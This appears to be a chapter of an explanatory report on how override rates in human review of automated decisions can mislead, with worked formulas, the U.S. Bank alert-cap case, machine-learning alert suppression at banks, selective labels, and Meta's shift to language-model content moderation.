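The earlier formula for the override rate used a single term, $w$, for reversals of correct decisions. To calculate them band by band, let $n_i$ be the number of decisions in band $i$, $e_i$ the share of them that are wrong, and $r_i$ the share that people review. Let $h$ be the catch rate and $f$ the share of correct decisions that reviewers reverse when they see them. The number of overrides is

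$$O = \sum_i n_i r_i \big[e_i h + (1-e_i) f\big]$$

If $N$ is the number of decisions and $R = \sum_i n_i r_i$ is the number of reviews, the two rates are

$$\text{per reviewed case} = \frac{O}{R}, \qquad \text{per decision} = \frac{O}{N}$$

The number of decisions that are wrong in the end is

$$\sum_i n_i e_i (1 - r_i h) + \sum_i n_i r_i (1-e_i) f$$

The first sum counts uncaught errors and the second counts errors that reviewers introduce. When people review everything and never reverse a correct decision, the total is the number of errors times the share that reviewers miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, uses the same product for the share of flawed outputs that get past a checker. In the invented example, that is 3.1% times 20%, or 0.62% of all decisions.

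Suppose reviewers now reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see.

| Bands reviewed | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Override rate per reviewed case | Decisions wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1,200 | 35 | 24.7% | 1,935 |
| C and D | 1,840 | 127 | 13.1% | 1,387 |
| B, C and D | 2,240 | 372 | 6.5% | 1,232 |
| All four | 2,480 | 969 | 3.4% | 1,589 |

Wrong overrides make up about 3% of all overrides when reviewers see only band D, and 28% when they see every case. The share rises because the AI makes fewer errors in the other bands, so more of the decisions that reviewers could change are already right. Reviewing band A corrects 240 errors but creates 597, so the organisation ends up with more wrong decisions than it would without that review. With these numbers, reviewing a decision reduces expected errors only if the AI's chance of error is above about 1.2%.

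*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found this pattern with an AI checker in place of a person. The system chose between plans by majority vote, and the checker could overrule the vote in contested cases. It corrected 90 wrong choices and overturned 175 right ones. The wrong interventions tended to come where the vote was clearer, with the winning plan holding a median 70% of the votes, compared with 56% where the checker fixed a mistake. Restricting the checker to close votes produced no gain on held-out data, where it corrected 38 wrong choices and overturned 39 right ones.

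People in experiments have reversed far more than 1% of correct recommendations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of an AI's incorrect recommendations and failed to adopt 18.4% of its correct ones. If the reviewers of bands C and D behaved like this, they would correct about 807 errors and reverse about 2,337 correct decisions. They would override 21% of the cases they reviewed, compared with the original 12.3%. About 4,630 decisions would be wrong, compared with 3,100 without review. Trained reviewers may do much better than these participants, but a high override rate can come from review that adds more errors than it corrects.

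An override may also replace one wrong answer with another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. With one form of assistance, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion got the question right only 28.9% of the time. The formulas above assume that reversing a wrong decision always fixes it, which is true of a yes-or-no decision but not of a diagnosis or a calculated payment.

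Override rates in hospitals are also a poor guide to whether the overrides are right. Prescribing software warns clinicians about problems such as allergies and high doses, and a clinician who goes ahead anyway overrides the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Override rates also varied by type of warning, so a hospital could change its overall rate just by adding or removing one type.

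*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues against treating such overrides as system failures, because each records what a clinician preferred for a particular patient. That makes them useful data, but if only 29.4% are appropriate, a system trained to agree with them would learn many mistakes.

### Three causes of the same figure

If reviewers never reverse a correct decision, as before, each of the following changes would by itself lower the override rate per decision from 1.84% to 0.92%.

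| Change | Cases reviewed | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (review of C and D) | 15,000 | 12.3% | 1.84% | 1,260 |
| The AI's errors halve in every band | 15,000 | 6.1% | 0.92% | 630 |
| The catch rate halves to 40% | 15,000 | 6.1% | 0.92% | 2,180 |
| Inflated scores keep half of C and half of D from review | 7,500 | 12.3% | 0.92% | 2,180 |

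A better AI and less careful reviewers produce the same two override rates, but the better AI halves the number of uncaught errors, while the less careful reviewers raise it by 73%. Inflated scores, which make the AI look more certain than it should be, increase uncaught errors as much as less careful reviewers do. They leave the override rate per reviewed case at 12.3%, so an organisation that reported only that rate would show no change.

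The drop in reviews from 15,000 to 7,500 could alert someone to the inflated scores, but a change in routing doesn't always reduce the number of reviews. Suppose a retrained triage system sends reviewers 2,500 cases from band D, 2,500 from band C and 10,000 from band B. Reviewers see 15,000 cases with 1,150 errors and override 920. Both rates and the number of reviews are now the same as with a better AI or with less careful reviewers, and 2,180 errors again go uncaught.

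The formulas show why the override rates cannot identify the cause. Given the review share, you can calculate either rate from the other, so having both adds no information. If reviewers never reverse correct decisions, an override rate of 6.1% means only that the AI's error rate in the queue times the catch rate equals 6.1%. The AI could be wrong in 15.3% of reviewed cases with a catch rate of 40%, or in 7.7% with a catch rate of 80%.

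If overrides can be wrong, reviewers who never opened a case and reversed about one in 16 at random would also produce a rate of 6.1%. In bands C and D, they would correct about 141 errors and reverse about 779 correct decisions.

Errors in unreviewed cases do not enter either rate. If band A contained 3,000 errors instead of 300, every override rate in the table of causes would stay the same. Medical researchers face this problem when only patients who test positive get a definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only if a blood marker is above a set level, so they know little about cancer in men below it. The paper simulates statistical corrections for this gap and concludes that they are inadequate when the test misses few cases. An AI's most confident decisions may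 present the same difficulty, because they are numerous but rarely wrong.

Simoiu and colleagues show that different thresholds can produce identical rates, using two hypothetical settings for police searches of red and blue drivers. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first setting, police apply a lower threshold to red drivers (30% against 35%). In the second, they apply a lower one to blue drivers (25% against 30%). The rates match despite the reversed discrimination because the distribution of risk within each group differs between the settings, and neither rate measures that distribution.

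Simoiu and colleagues had to add assumptions to estimate the thresholds from real data. They modelled the risk among stopped drivers as a combination of a race effect and a police department effect, then fitted the model to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina. An organisation with many review teams could try something similar, but its conclusions would depend on whether the differences between teams followed the pattern the model assumes. Otherwise, separating the causes requires an audit that measures errors independently of the reviewers' decisions.

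*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. The comparison works only if the error rate comes from the same cases the operator saw. In the starting example, dividing the 12.3% override rate by the AI's overall error rate of 3.1% would give an impossible catch rate of almost 400%. Dividing it by the 15.3% error rate in the queue gives the correct 80%. An operator who overrides nothing may still be reviewing if the queue is short and easy. With an 80% catch rate, an operator who sees 200 cases from band A has about a 45% chance of overriding none.

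Review speed and reviewers' confidence can also be misleading signs of how careful a review was. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court cases with an AI assistant were over 25% faster and also more accurate, so faster reviews don't necessarily mean that people have stopped looking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident while missing defects because they had run only generic checks.

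### Measuring the effect of the mix

An organisation can at least calculate how much of a change in the override rate comes from a different mix of reviewed cases. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing two rates in 1955, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out in modern notation. For override rates, let $s_k$ be the share of reviewed cases in category $k$ and $o_k$ the override rate in that category. Then

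$$\text{change in rate} = \sum_k \bar{o}_k\,\Delta s_k + \sum_k \bar{s}_k\,\Delta o_k$$

Here $\Delta$ means the change between two periods and a bar means the average over the two periods. The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of changes in override rates within categories. The calculation needs only totals for each category, so, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, an organisation can publish them without disclosing individual records.

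Suppose half of band D stops reaching reviewers while the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The override rate per reviewed case then falls from 12.3% to 7.4%. By Kitagawa's formula, about 2 points of the drop come from the changed mix of cases and almost 3 points from lower override rates within bands C and D. The formula does not show whether those lower rates come from a better AI or less careful reviewers. It also requires an override rate for every category in both periods, so it cannot be applied directly when the organisation starts to review a previously unreviewed band.

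The choice of categories also affects the result. If the AI becomes overconfident and gives half of band D the scores of band C, reviewers still see all 15,000 cases and still override 12.3%. But band C now contains many of the harder cases, and its override rate rises from 6.4% to 9.9%. In the formula, an easier mix would appear to have lowered the overall rate by 2.6 points, and higher override rates within the bands would appear to have raised it by the same amount, even though reviewers saw the same cases and made the same decisions. Grouping cases by something the AI does not score, such as claim type or the amount of money involved, avoids this error.

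## Bank monitoring: thresholds set to fit the staff

For years U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the country, limited its money-laundering alerts to roughly the number its staff could review. It tested what it was missing because of the limits, stopped testing when the results were bad, and hid the limits from its regulator. Its parent company later admitted this to settle a criminal case, so the court papers contain figures that usually stay unknown.

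American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. U.S. Bank had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction of at least \$5,000 gave it reason to suspect a crime. It normally had 30 days from detection to file, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018).

Software screens transactions first and raises alerts. Some alerts come from written rules that match patterns such as a series of cash withdrawals, and others from a model that scores how unusual a transaction is for that customer. An investigator examines the account behind each alert and either closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report (SAR). The alert threshold is therefore an escalation threshold. It determines how many alerts investigators receive, and activity below it normally goes unexamined.

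### Reports per alert

Banks track the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). If the software's flag counts as its decision, every alert closed without a SAR is an override, so a bank that files SARs on 30% of its alerts overrides the other 70%.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a bank reviews 1,500 alerts a month and files SARs on 40% of the 500 highest-scoring alerts and 25% of the other 1,000. That makes 450 SARs, or 30% of alerts. If the bank raises the threshold so that it reviews only the top 500, it files 200 SARs, or 40% of alerts. The override rate falls from 70% to 60% and the software looks more precise, but the bank files 250 fewer SARs a month.

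A SAR differs from a correction, however, because it records a suspicion. The bank may never learn whether the customer was laundering money, so a closed alert does not prove that the software was wrong. U.S. Bank closed one alert involving the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender later convicted of racketeering and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent accepted as accurate, describes what happened after software flagged the brother's account in April 2011. An analyst found a series of \$50,000 payments from Tucker's lending companies and asked the branch to explain the activity. A branch employee was reluctant to contact such a valuable customer. With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without filing a SAR, so the alert would count as a false alarm in the bank's statistics.

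### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

In 2004, U.S. Bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring program. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month and raised alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest totals. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts, an example of the capacity rule described in an earlier section. It could instead have chosen a score that corresponded to a certain level of risk and reviewed everything above it.

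Although the bank grew, it cut monthly Security Blanket alerts from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also ran 22 rules, called Queries, and capped alerts from the six that usually produced the most. For several rules on wire transfers, staff used a process they called "triage" to pick which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, those rules flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

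The bank set the caps to fit its staffing. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than \$340 billion in assets, it had 32. In December 2009, its anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that SARs would be 47% higher that year than in 2007 and inquiries from law enforcement 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. He called the team "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

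That July, employees proposed a database that would raise an alert when the bank received a subpoena or other legal demand about a customer. A grand jury subpoena is a strong reason to examine an account, whatever score the software gives it. The employees expected 340 alerts a month. The same officer replied that the database was not practical until the bank had staff to work the alerts, and the bank did not adopt the proposal then.

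### What the bank found below the threshold

From at least 2007, the bank checked several Queries by below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of cases that the system did not escalate. Employees selected alerts just below the threshold, and investigators reviewed them as if they had been above it. If the threshold was set sensibly, few of these alerts should have led to a SAR.

| Test | Cases below the threshold | Result |
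|---|---|---|
| Bank, to October 2009 | 47 items less than 10% outside the threshold | 17 led to a SAR (36%) |
| Bank, year to November 2011 | Samples from four Queries | 30% to 80% led to a SAR |
| Consultant, 2014 | 68 accounts flagged by Queries | 26 "productive or potentially productive" (38%) |
| Consultant, 2014 | 97 accounts flagged by Security Blanket | 21 "productive or potentially productive" (22%) |

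The officer's 2009 memo gives the first rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The bank hired the consultant after senior managers learned of the caps. The consultant applied a looser standard than the bank's investigators, counting an account as "productive or potentially productive" if the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for its activity. The samples are also small, but finding 17 reportable cases in 47 would be very unlikely if almost nothing suspicious lay below the threshold.

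Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough people to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012, it stopped the testing. The reason recorded in the committee's minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found this way would eventually move above the threshold and get reviewed anyway. The employee who devised this explanation had a small sample in which fewer than half had done so, and the explanation did not account for the delay for those who did. According to the Statement of Facts, the primary reason for stopping was the high SAR rates, which the bank was not addressing because it lacked resources. The employee who wrote the minutes deliberately left this reason out because he knew the regulator could ask to read them.

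An examiner from the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents with monthly alert targets and below-threshold results. But officials did not disclose that resources determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. When new compliance officers arrived in 2012, the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, told them that the OCC knew about the practice. In 2013, he removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The anti-money-laundering officer whom the bank had replaced told another senior manager that the programme was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

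His successor had meanwhile ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The new thresholds appeared to be based on risk, but the number of investigators still determined where they were set. The caps on Queries remained until 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the restrictions and began asking questions.

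### The missing reports and the penalties

Under a 2015 agreement with the OCC, the bank reviewed old transactions, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering transactions worth about \$719 million. Each part of the analysis was limited to six-month periods, so it did not count everything the bank had missed since 2009.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributes 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than \$318 million, to alert suppression (the caps and related limits). Another 431 concerned Western Union money transfers by people without accounts, which the bank allowed at its branches but never ran through its monitoring software. The remaining 162 concerned high-risk customers and cash services. Alert suppression therefore accounts for about 72% of the late reports but less than half the money.

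The re-analysis produced about one SAR for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the bank's own tests. This is probably partly because the tests sampled alerts just under the threshold, where the scores were highest, while the re-analysis covered a much wider range of activity. A sample from just below a threshold helps a bank decide whether to lower it a little, but applying the same rate to everything further down would overstate the number of missing reports.

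In February 2018, prosecutors charged the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, with two felony violations and agreed to defer the prosecution for two years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* puts the penalty at \$528 million, a \$453 million forfeiture plus a \$75 million OCC fine. FinCEN set a penalty of \$185 million but credited the other payments, so the bank owed it \$70 million more. The Federal Reserve also reached an agreement with the bank. Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* gives the total as more than \$613 million. The penalties covered both the caps and other conduct, including the bank's failure to report Tucker's transactions on time.

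Two years later, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, \$450,000. FinCEN said he had failed to prevent the violations even though subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. The bank has spent more than \$200 million on its monitoring since 2015 and increased its compliance staff by 156%.

SearchSpace was conventional software that scored transactions and applied rules. People set the caps and kept them after tests had shown their drawbacks. The case is evidence about how an organisation under pressure chooses a threshold, and citing it as an AI failure would be a mistake.

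### Machine learning in the alert queue

Banks' monitoring systems now have many more transactions to check. In Hong Kong, an index of transactions on the Faster Payment System, which moves money between accounts, rose 229% in four years, according to *Supporting AI adoption in AML/CFT* (2026) from the HKMA, the city's banking supervisor. The HKMA says that static, rule-based controls are under growing strain and that AI is already embedded in anti-money-laundering work. If a bank's transactions grew that much while its number of alerts stayed fixed, the share it examined would fall by about 70%.

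A machine-learning model can sit between the rules and the investigators. The rules raise alerts as before, and the model scores each one, usually after training on past alerts that people closed or reported. The bank can then use the scores in three ways:

- **Ranking** puts the highest-scoring alerts first. Investigators still see every alert if they reach the end of the queue.
- **Suppression** stops low-scoring alerts from entering the queue, so they no longer count in the share of reviewed alerts that lead to a SAR.
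- **Automatic closure** records a low-scoring alert as closed, although no person has looked at it. If the bank counts it together with alerts that people closed, the statistics overstate how much human review took place.

*AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a paper from the Dutch banks' trade association, the NVB, covers threshold selection, human oversight and monitoring of live models. AML Intelligence reports that it describes some models that generate alerts and others that score existing alerts and automatically discard those below a threshold. Like the HKMA's remarks on adoption, the banks' own account shows that the practice is in use, but not how many reportable cases the discarded alerts contain.

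Suppression also predates these models. To avoid duplicate work, U.S. Bank barred Queries from raising an alert on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. FinCEN reports that a review of three Queries concluded the rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts in 2013. The Justice Department's complaint gives the figure as up to 6,000.

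A model can filter out alerts far more accurately than a 90-day rule, but its errors are harder to notice. Suppose a bank's rules raise 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 deserve a SAR, and investigators correctly judge every alert they review. The model discards 6,000 alerts, including 30 of the 500. Investigators now review 60% fewer alerts, and the share leading to a SAR rises from 5% to about 12% (470 of 4,000), even though the bank files 6% fewer SARs.

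Then launderers change their methods, and 150 of the 500 reportable cases end up among the discarded alerts. Investigators find the other 350, which make up about 9% of the alerts they review. The bank now misses 30% of reportable cases, yet its rate is still well above the 5% it had before it bought the model. A manager who notices the drop from 12% to 9% might wrongly conclude that there is less laundering.

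New training data will not necessarily fix this, because nobody checks the alerts that the model discards, a problem known as selective labels. The model also learns the investigators' mistakes. A model trained on U.S. Bank's records would have treated the alert on Tucker's brother as an example of harmless activity.

### The case for fewer alerts

Reviewing fewer alerts can still be the right decision. Even in U.S. Bank's re-analysis, which looked for activity the bank should have caught, roughly ten out of 11 alerts led to no SAR. The time spent reviewing those alerts could have gone to better leads. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, calls for the industry to move beyond traditional transaction monitoring, adopt reasonable risk-based controls and give agencies highly useful information. The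 group has an obvious interest in cheaper monitoring, but the law also requires anti-money-laundering programmes to be risk-based.

U.S. Bank made a version of this argument in internal memos, which said it was cutting Security Blanket alerts to concentrate on Queries, because Queries were more likely to find suspicious activity. The consultant's figures support the comparison. They suggest that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 from April 2006 to December 2008. That is about 17 SARs from up to 500 extra alerts a month, or as many as 29 investigations per SAR. Just below the Query thresholds, 30% to 80% of tested alerts led to a SAR, so each SAR would have taken between one and four investigations.

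So the bank had a reasonable argument for moving investigators from Security Blanket to Queries. But it also capped Queries, its most productive source of alerts, and no minutes recorded a reason for those caps. If the bank had wanted to save effort for the best leads, the below-threshold results should have led it to raise the caps on Queries first.

Whether pruning is defensible depends on the evidence for the threshold and on what the bank does when that evidence changes. Under the standard in the Statement of Facts, management should test the thresholds, document why they suit the bank's risks, and have the system independently validated. The bank must also assign enough staff for its risks and transaction volume. By that standard, a bank may discard a group of alerts after people have sampled it and found almost nothing to report. If a later sample finds a good deal to report, the bank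 has to lower the threshold, and hire if necessary. U.S. Bank sampled its alerts but treated the number of investigators as fixed, so no result could have changed what it did.

Validation failed for a similar reason. The OCC had recommended independent validation since 2008, but the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign that he had read it. He assured the colleague that signing was "not making any representation that you are validating anything." He noted that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

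A bank pays its investigators, but most of the harm from unreported laundering falls on other people. If the bank sets its threshold by applying the earlier cost rule only to its own costs, the threshold will be too high for everyone else. Penalties can correct this, but only if a regulator finds out what the bank isn't reviewing.

### US guidance on overrides

Supervisors have for years treated overrides as a warning sign about models. In guidance on model risk (the harm that can come from relying on a faulty or misused model), OCC (2011) told banks to analyse cases in which staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output. According to the guidance, which the Federal Reserve also issued as SR 11-7, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, was often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

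The second of those signs is more useful than the first, because it requires the bank to check whether the overrides were right. The passage does not warn about a low or falling rate. In the invented example of a bank that cuts its alerts from 1,500 to 500, the override rate falls from 70% to 60%, so a supervisor who relied on the rate would have less reason for concern after the cut. Tracking how overrides perform would not reveal the problem either, because staff cannot override alerts they never receive.

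On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced that guidance, along with a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the advice to monitor models and compare their output with real outcomes, but does not mention overrides. The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, although the agencies can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

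The guidance would cover only some parts of a modern alert system. It covers machine-learning models that score alerts, but not simple deterministic rules, which U.S. Bank's Queries appear to have been. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so a language model that reads an alert and closes it would fall outside the guidance even if it did the same job as a covered scoring model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

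## Content moderation: what happens to cases nobody reviews

For several years, U.S. Bank staff checked activity just below the alert threshold, which gave the bank some idea of what its alert caps excluded. Social media platforms have a similar gap on a far larger scale. According to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), posts reach human reviewers either because enforcement software sends them or because users report them. The reviewers' decisions then serve as labels for training the software. If neither the software nor a user flags a post, nobody labels it, and the platform has no record of whether leaving it up was right.

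### Answers only where someone looked

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this kind of gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions as an example. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Because judges choose whom to release, a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for those refused bail.

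The gap limits what an organisation can work out about its AI. In the earlier invented example, people review 15,000 of 100,000 decisions, and 2,300 of those are wrong. Even if reviewers noticed every one of these errors, the other 85,000 decisions could in principle all be right or all be wrong. With $r$ as the review share and $e$ as the AI's error rate on reviewed cases,

$$re \;\le\; \text{overall error rate} \;\le\; re + (1-r)$$

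which gives a range from 2.3% to 87.3%. The true rate in the example is 3.1%. Nobody would take the upper limit seriously, but any narrower estimate needs an assumption about the unreviewed decisions, usually that the AI's confidence is as good a guide there as it is in the queue.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student while advising a company on using machine learning for small loans. He could check the model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because they had made those loans and recorded whether the borrowers repaid, but not where it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made.

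He explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that measures how much this matters. Let a loan to someone who defaults cost 1, and a refusal to someone who would have repaid cost $\ell$. Take an applicant whom the officers refused and the AI would accept. If the applicant would have defaulted, the AI does worse than the officers by 1. If not, it does better by $\ell$. The comparison between the AI and the officers is therefore uncertain by

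$$(1+\ell) \times \text{share of applicants the officers refused and the AI would accept}$$

If that group makes up 10% of applicants and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the AI might make anywhere from ten fewer to ten more mistakes per 100 applicants than the officers, on this group alone. More records from the same officers would not narrow this range, but a randomised trial with a stricter and a more lenient set of officers could, because each set reveals outcomes that the other might not.

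Platforms have an easier problem than judges in one respect, because they can have someone read any post, so labels are missing only because review costs money. But platforms learn less from what happens after a decision. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that a purchase can be found to be fraudulent only if the fraud system lets it through. The cardholder will often complain about a fraudulent purchase, but a threat that stays online may produce no complaint, and the "correct" label for it is still someone's interpretation of the platform's rules.

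### How retraining shrinks the queue

Selective labels do more damage when the platform uses them to retrain its model. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a month. Its model estimates the chance that each post breaks the rules, removes posts above 80%, leaves up posts below 20% and sends the rest to reviewers with its best guess. In the first month, 10,000 posts fall in the middle, most of them insults that might be jokes. The model's guess is wrong for 3,000 of these, and reviewers correct 2,400. Another 1,200 posts are threats in a coded phrase that was not in the model's training data. The model gives them a 5% chance of breaking the rules, so they stay up and no reviewer sees them.

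The platform then retrains the model on the reviewers' 10,000 decisions. The model gets better at predicting how reviewers judge insults, so its scores for insults move towards 0% or 100% and fewer posts fall in the middle. None of the 10,000 reviewed posts contained the coded phrase, so the threats still score 5%. People notice that the phrase gets threats past the model, and the number of threats grows by half each month.

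| Month | Posts reviewed | Overrides | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Coded threats left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24% | 0.24% | 1,200 |
| After one round | 4,000 | 480 | 12% | 0.05% | 1,800 |
| After two rounds | 1,500 | 90 | 6% | 0.01% | 2,700 |

Part of the drop in overrides is a real improvement, because the model now treats most insults as trained reviewers would. But the first month's labels included 600 errors that reviewers had missed, and the model learned from those too. If reviewers tend to misread a certain kind of sarcasm, the retrained model will misread it in the same way. The model and the reviewer then agree on the wrong answer, so the platform counts no override.

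Leitão and colleagues describe the same difficulty in payment fraud, where analysts might see 5% of purchases, the ones hardest for the model to classify. Learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case, so the system cannot retrain itself on the data it collects in normal use. One proposed solution is to model how the analysts decide and fill in the missing decisions. That fails when the unreviewed cases differ from the reviewed ones, which they will if the system chose cases by confidence. Another approach, which Leitão and colleagues attribute to De-Arteaga and co-workers (2018), uses expert consensus. Where experts agree about a type of case, their shared decision can be used where a human decision is missing. This doesn't work for a phrase that no reviewer has read, because there is no consensus about it.

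The model needs labels from outside the queue. Lykouris and Weng's second queue supplies a few, since it sends reviewers posts chosen for what the model can learn from them. User reports supply more, but only if someone who sees a post objects to it, and members of a group that trades coded threats have little reason to report one another.

### Meta's higher bar for removal

In January 2025, Meta raised the confidence its software needs to remove a post automatically. It also decided to aim its automated systems at severe violations, such as drugs and terrorism, and to review milder ones only when users report them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that this recalibration might matter more than the other changes Meta announced at the same time, including the replacement of its fact-checking programme with volunteers' notes.

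Raising the score threshold for automatic removal reduces mistaken removals even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts with scores above 80%. Of these, 6,000 score above 95%, and 2% of them are harmless. The other 4,000 score between 80% and 95%, and 12% of them are harmless. That makes 600 mistaken removals, or 6%. If the platform removes only posts that score above 95%, it makes 120 mistaken removals, or 2%. Post owners have fewer removals to appeal, so reviewers restore fewer posts. But 3,520 posts that break the rules now stay up unless a reviewer or user intervenes, and statistics about removals don't count these as mistakes.

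Meta says its 2025 changes cut mistakes and has called the results positive. But TechRound, a technology news site, reports that prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break the rules, rose for some kinds of content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025. Bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, and violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the increase to adjusting its filters to avoid false takedowns. For bullying, the increase is roughly one extra view in every 10,000, or about 100,000 per billion views.

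For posts nobody reviews, prevalence is a better guide than the override rate because Meta estimates it from a sample of what users see, including posts the software didn't escalate. Widely viewed posts dominate that sample, so a failure confined to small groups, or to a language with few speakers, would barely change the estimate.

Meta also relaxed its rules in January 2025, permitting some previously prohibited criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people, according to Platformer. Removing such a post became a mistake under the new rules. Comparing mistakes before and after the change would therefore mix the effect of the threshold with the effect of the rules.

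TechRound reports that by early 2025 Meta was also using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. As with the models that discard bank alerts, this can lower the override rate even if the flagging software stays the same, because reviewers no longer see many of the harmless posts whose flags they would have overridden. Any violating posts that the models take out of the queue by mistake stay up.

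### Language models in the reviewer's place

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and names Accenture as one of the firms whose moderators Meta has paid. Meta said it would deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods, and that the rules would not change.

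Meta's announcement included results from early tests. The systems found and dealt with 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. After a wider test, another system cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that it previously covered about 80 languages.

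The scam result is the best evidence against the pessimistic view of retraining, because software found violations where people had not been looking. But Meta did not report how many genuine messages or accounts the system blocked. The fall in celebrity reports counts as evidence only if users kept reporting as often as before. Only the solicitation result covers both missed violations and mistaken enforcement, and it concerns one narrow category.

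Three months later, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) relays the report. The models were checking ads as well as posts, and Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, though it denied that cost was the motive. For some types of content, it planned to automate more than 90% of requests by the end of 2026. The Decoder dates the first half of the shift to 2025, while iFeng places it in 2026, which would make the change considerably faster.

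If a language model replaces the human reviewer, the post has not been escalated in the sense used here, because no person sees it. Counting it as reviewed would overstate human review, just as counting automatically closed alerts as reviewed does at banks. The human override rate also depends on which posts the model takes, even if the first-line software makes the same decisions. Suppose people used to review 1,000 posts and override the software on 200. If the model takes the 500 easiest posts, which would have produced 20 overrides, people now override 180 of 500, or 36%. If it takes the 500 hardest, they override 20 of 500, or 4%.

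The new models were trained partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Most appeals begin when the platform acts against a post and its owner objects, so the records contain many wrongly removed posts and few violations that the platform overlooked. They also leave out cases where the owner never appealed. The Decoder reports that one employee complained the models were still removing or "shadow-banning" harmless posts. Shadow-banning means hiding a post from other people without telling its owner, who then has no reason to appeal, so the mistake doesn't appear in the appeal records.

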